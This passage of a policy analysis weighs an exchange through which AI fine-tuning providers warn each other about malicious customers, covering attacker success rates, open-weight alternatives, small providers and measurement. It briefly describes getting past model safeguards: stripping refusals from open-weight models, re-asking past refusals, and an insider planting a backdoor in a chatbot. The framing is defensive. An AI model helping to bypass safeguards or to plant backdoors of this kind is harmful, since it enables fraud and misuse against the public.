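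- **The providers' detectors make independent mistakes.** If all four had exactly the same blind spots, an unchanged file would succeed either everywhere or nowhere. The success rate would be 50% with or without sharing.
- **The attacker learns nothing from a refusal.** In practice, a provider's reasons for a rejection can help the attacker prepare the next attempt.

The calculation also leaves out two benefits. It counts an attack as a success once the attacker has a tuned model, but a later warning could lead the provider to find that model and switch it off. It also covers only one attacker, and a description of Norwell's method could help the first provider that the next attacker tries, which would lower the 50% limit for that attacker.

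### Attackers who use open-weight models

The main objection to sharing is that attackers don't need a fine-tuning service. They can download an open-weight model and remove its refusals on their own hardware, where no provider can see the data. In the working draft *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) argues that this makes it impractical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users, and that policy should concentrate on the harm the misuse causes.

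Evidence from 2026 mostly supports the objection. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open-weight models on cyberattack tasks and found that the best were four to seven months behind the leading closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. A long simulated attack also cost much less, at an estimated $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again.

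GLM-5.3, a newer open-weight model, was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Researchers at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, found that simple techniques usually got past the model's safeguards (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

The gap is somewhat smaller for general ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts the average since January at four months. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers' own comparisons can make the gap look smaller than it is. GLM-5.2's developer rated it above Claude Opus 4.7 at coding, but when CAISI,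 the US government's AI testing centre, ran its own software test, GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

The objection is stronger for fine-tuning than these figures suggest, because they compare open-weight models with the best closed ones, which customers usually can't fine-tune. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches what the best closed model could do in September 2026, so an attacker gets a much stronger model by downloading it than by fine-tuning the far older Claude 3 Haiku. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is a more attractive target for fine-tuning than Haiku.

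A hosted service probably still matters to three groups of attackers. The first wants to teach a large model something new but can't run the training. Someone who only wants a model without refusals can download one, but a fraudster who wants a model to imitate a particular bank's staff has to train it. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte, so holding it in memory requires 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. An attacker can rent the chips, and AI coding tools keep making the work easier, but hosted services such as Tinker remove most of the difficulty.

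Some attackers need the model to run on a particular company's service. An employee who wants to plant a backdoor in an employer's chatbot, for example, has to use the employer's provider. Others want abilities that only closed models have, and this group will grow if providers open their newest models to fine-tuning. A government or a well-funded criminal group, though, gains little from a hosted service.

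Displacement could reduce the benefit of sharing. Suppose, as a rough example, that 30 of every 100 attackers would try hosted services and the rest would go straight to open-weight models. At a recognition rate of 60%, sharing would cut the number who succeed on a hosted service from about 28 to 22. If half of those six stopped attackers then switched to an open-weight model, sharing would have prevented three attacks out of 100. The 30 and the half are invented, and the real figures could be higher or lower.

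The objection applies equally to the checks providers already run on their own customers. Providers run them anyway, partly because they don't want to train and host a model that helps someone commit a crime. Once A has investigated Norwell, sending a warning takes little extra work. The objection is much stronger against an exchange that takes a lot of work or often harms honest customers than against one that is careful and takes little work.

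### Providers without staff to respond

No start-ups or smaller companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, as Schnabel and Crane point out, but admitting them wouldn't ensure that they could act on shared warnings. If an exchange sent 20 warnings a week and each took half an hour to check by hand, checking them would take ten hours a week, and a small provider may have nobody to do it.

One such provider can undo most of the benefit of sharing. Suppose three of the four providers detect 50% of attempts, the fourth, a small one, detects 20%, and all four have a recognition rate of 60%. An attacker who tries the small provider last then succeeds 78% of the time. If the small provider ignores the warnings it receives, the attacker succeeds 94% of the time, close to the 98% without any sharing. Warnings also help a weak provider more than a strong one. They would raise the small provider's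 chance of stopping a known attacker from 20% to 68%, and the others' from 50% to 80%.

Lantern is free and doesn't require members to write any software, but some still struggled to use it. At the end of 2024, 19 of its 26 members looked up signals by hand through a user interface, two had connected their own systems, and five hadn't finished getting access. Looking up warnings by hand would be too slow for fine-tuning, because a job can finish within an hour. The exchange should therefore supply software that checks each upload automatically and holds any job that matches.

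A person still has to read the matches. Lantern's staffing requirement protects users from careless decisions, but the same rule in a fine-tuning exchange would exclude the small providers that customers are most likely to try after being rejected elsewhere. The exchange could instead employ a few analysts for small providers to share, and limit how much customer data the analysts see by showing them only the examples that matched.

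Small providers might also come to depend too heavily on the exchange. BSR, the consultancy that assessed Lantern, warned that companies with few resources could treat Lantern as their only safety tool. A fine-tuning provider that relied only on warnings couldn't catch an attacker who came to it first. The exchange could require members to scan every upload themselves and help them set this up. The Tech Coalition offers child-safety teams similar help through a free programme called Pathways and a consulting service, Elevate, that it planned to launch in 2026 (Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025*).

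### Measuring whether it works

An exchange could judge itself by four numbers, each of which can mislead if members count it carelessly.

| Measure | What to count | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to warning | Hours from A's first flag to B's search of its records | A could appear faster by starting the clock only after its review |
| Share confirmed | Matched warnings that recipients confirmed with their own evidence | Members could copy A's verdict, or send only the most obvious cases |
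| Repeat attempts stopped | Malicious jobs that B caught because of a warning and would otherwise have missed | B may not know what it would have missed |
| Wrongful refusals | Honest customers whom B refused after a warning | Most refused customers never complain |

Reports of time to warning should give the slowest cases as well as the average. If nine warnings take a day and the tenth takes a month, the average is about four days, which doesn't describe any of them.

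To estimate how many repeat attempts it would have missed without the warning, B can run its ordinary checks on each file as if it had not received one. In 2025, Lantern's members acted on 17,778 pieces of content and 27,646 web addresses after receiving signals. The Tech Coalition counts only actions beyond those of the company that sent the signal, but it doesn't separate out material that recipients might have found by themselves.

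The exchange could also measure the recognition rate directly, since nobody knows whether it is closer to 30% or 90%. A tester would submit an attack file to one provider, wait for the warning to go out, and then submit reworded versions to the others from new accounts. The providers' managers would have to agree to this in advance without telling the reviewers. The tests should use mild subjects, so that a missed file doesn't produce a dangerous model.

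Wrongful refusals are the hardest to count. BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment* warned that companies acting on a mistaken signal might not explain their decision well enough for the user to appeal. A provider that explained nothing would receive few complaints and appear accurate. Independent reviewers should therefore re-examine a random sample of refusals, whether or not the customer appealed. Three mistakes in a sample of 50 would give an estimated error rate of 6%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 17%. A small exchange would need to combine several years of cases to narrow that range much.
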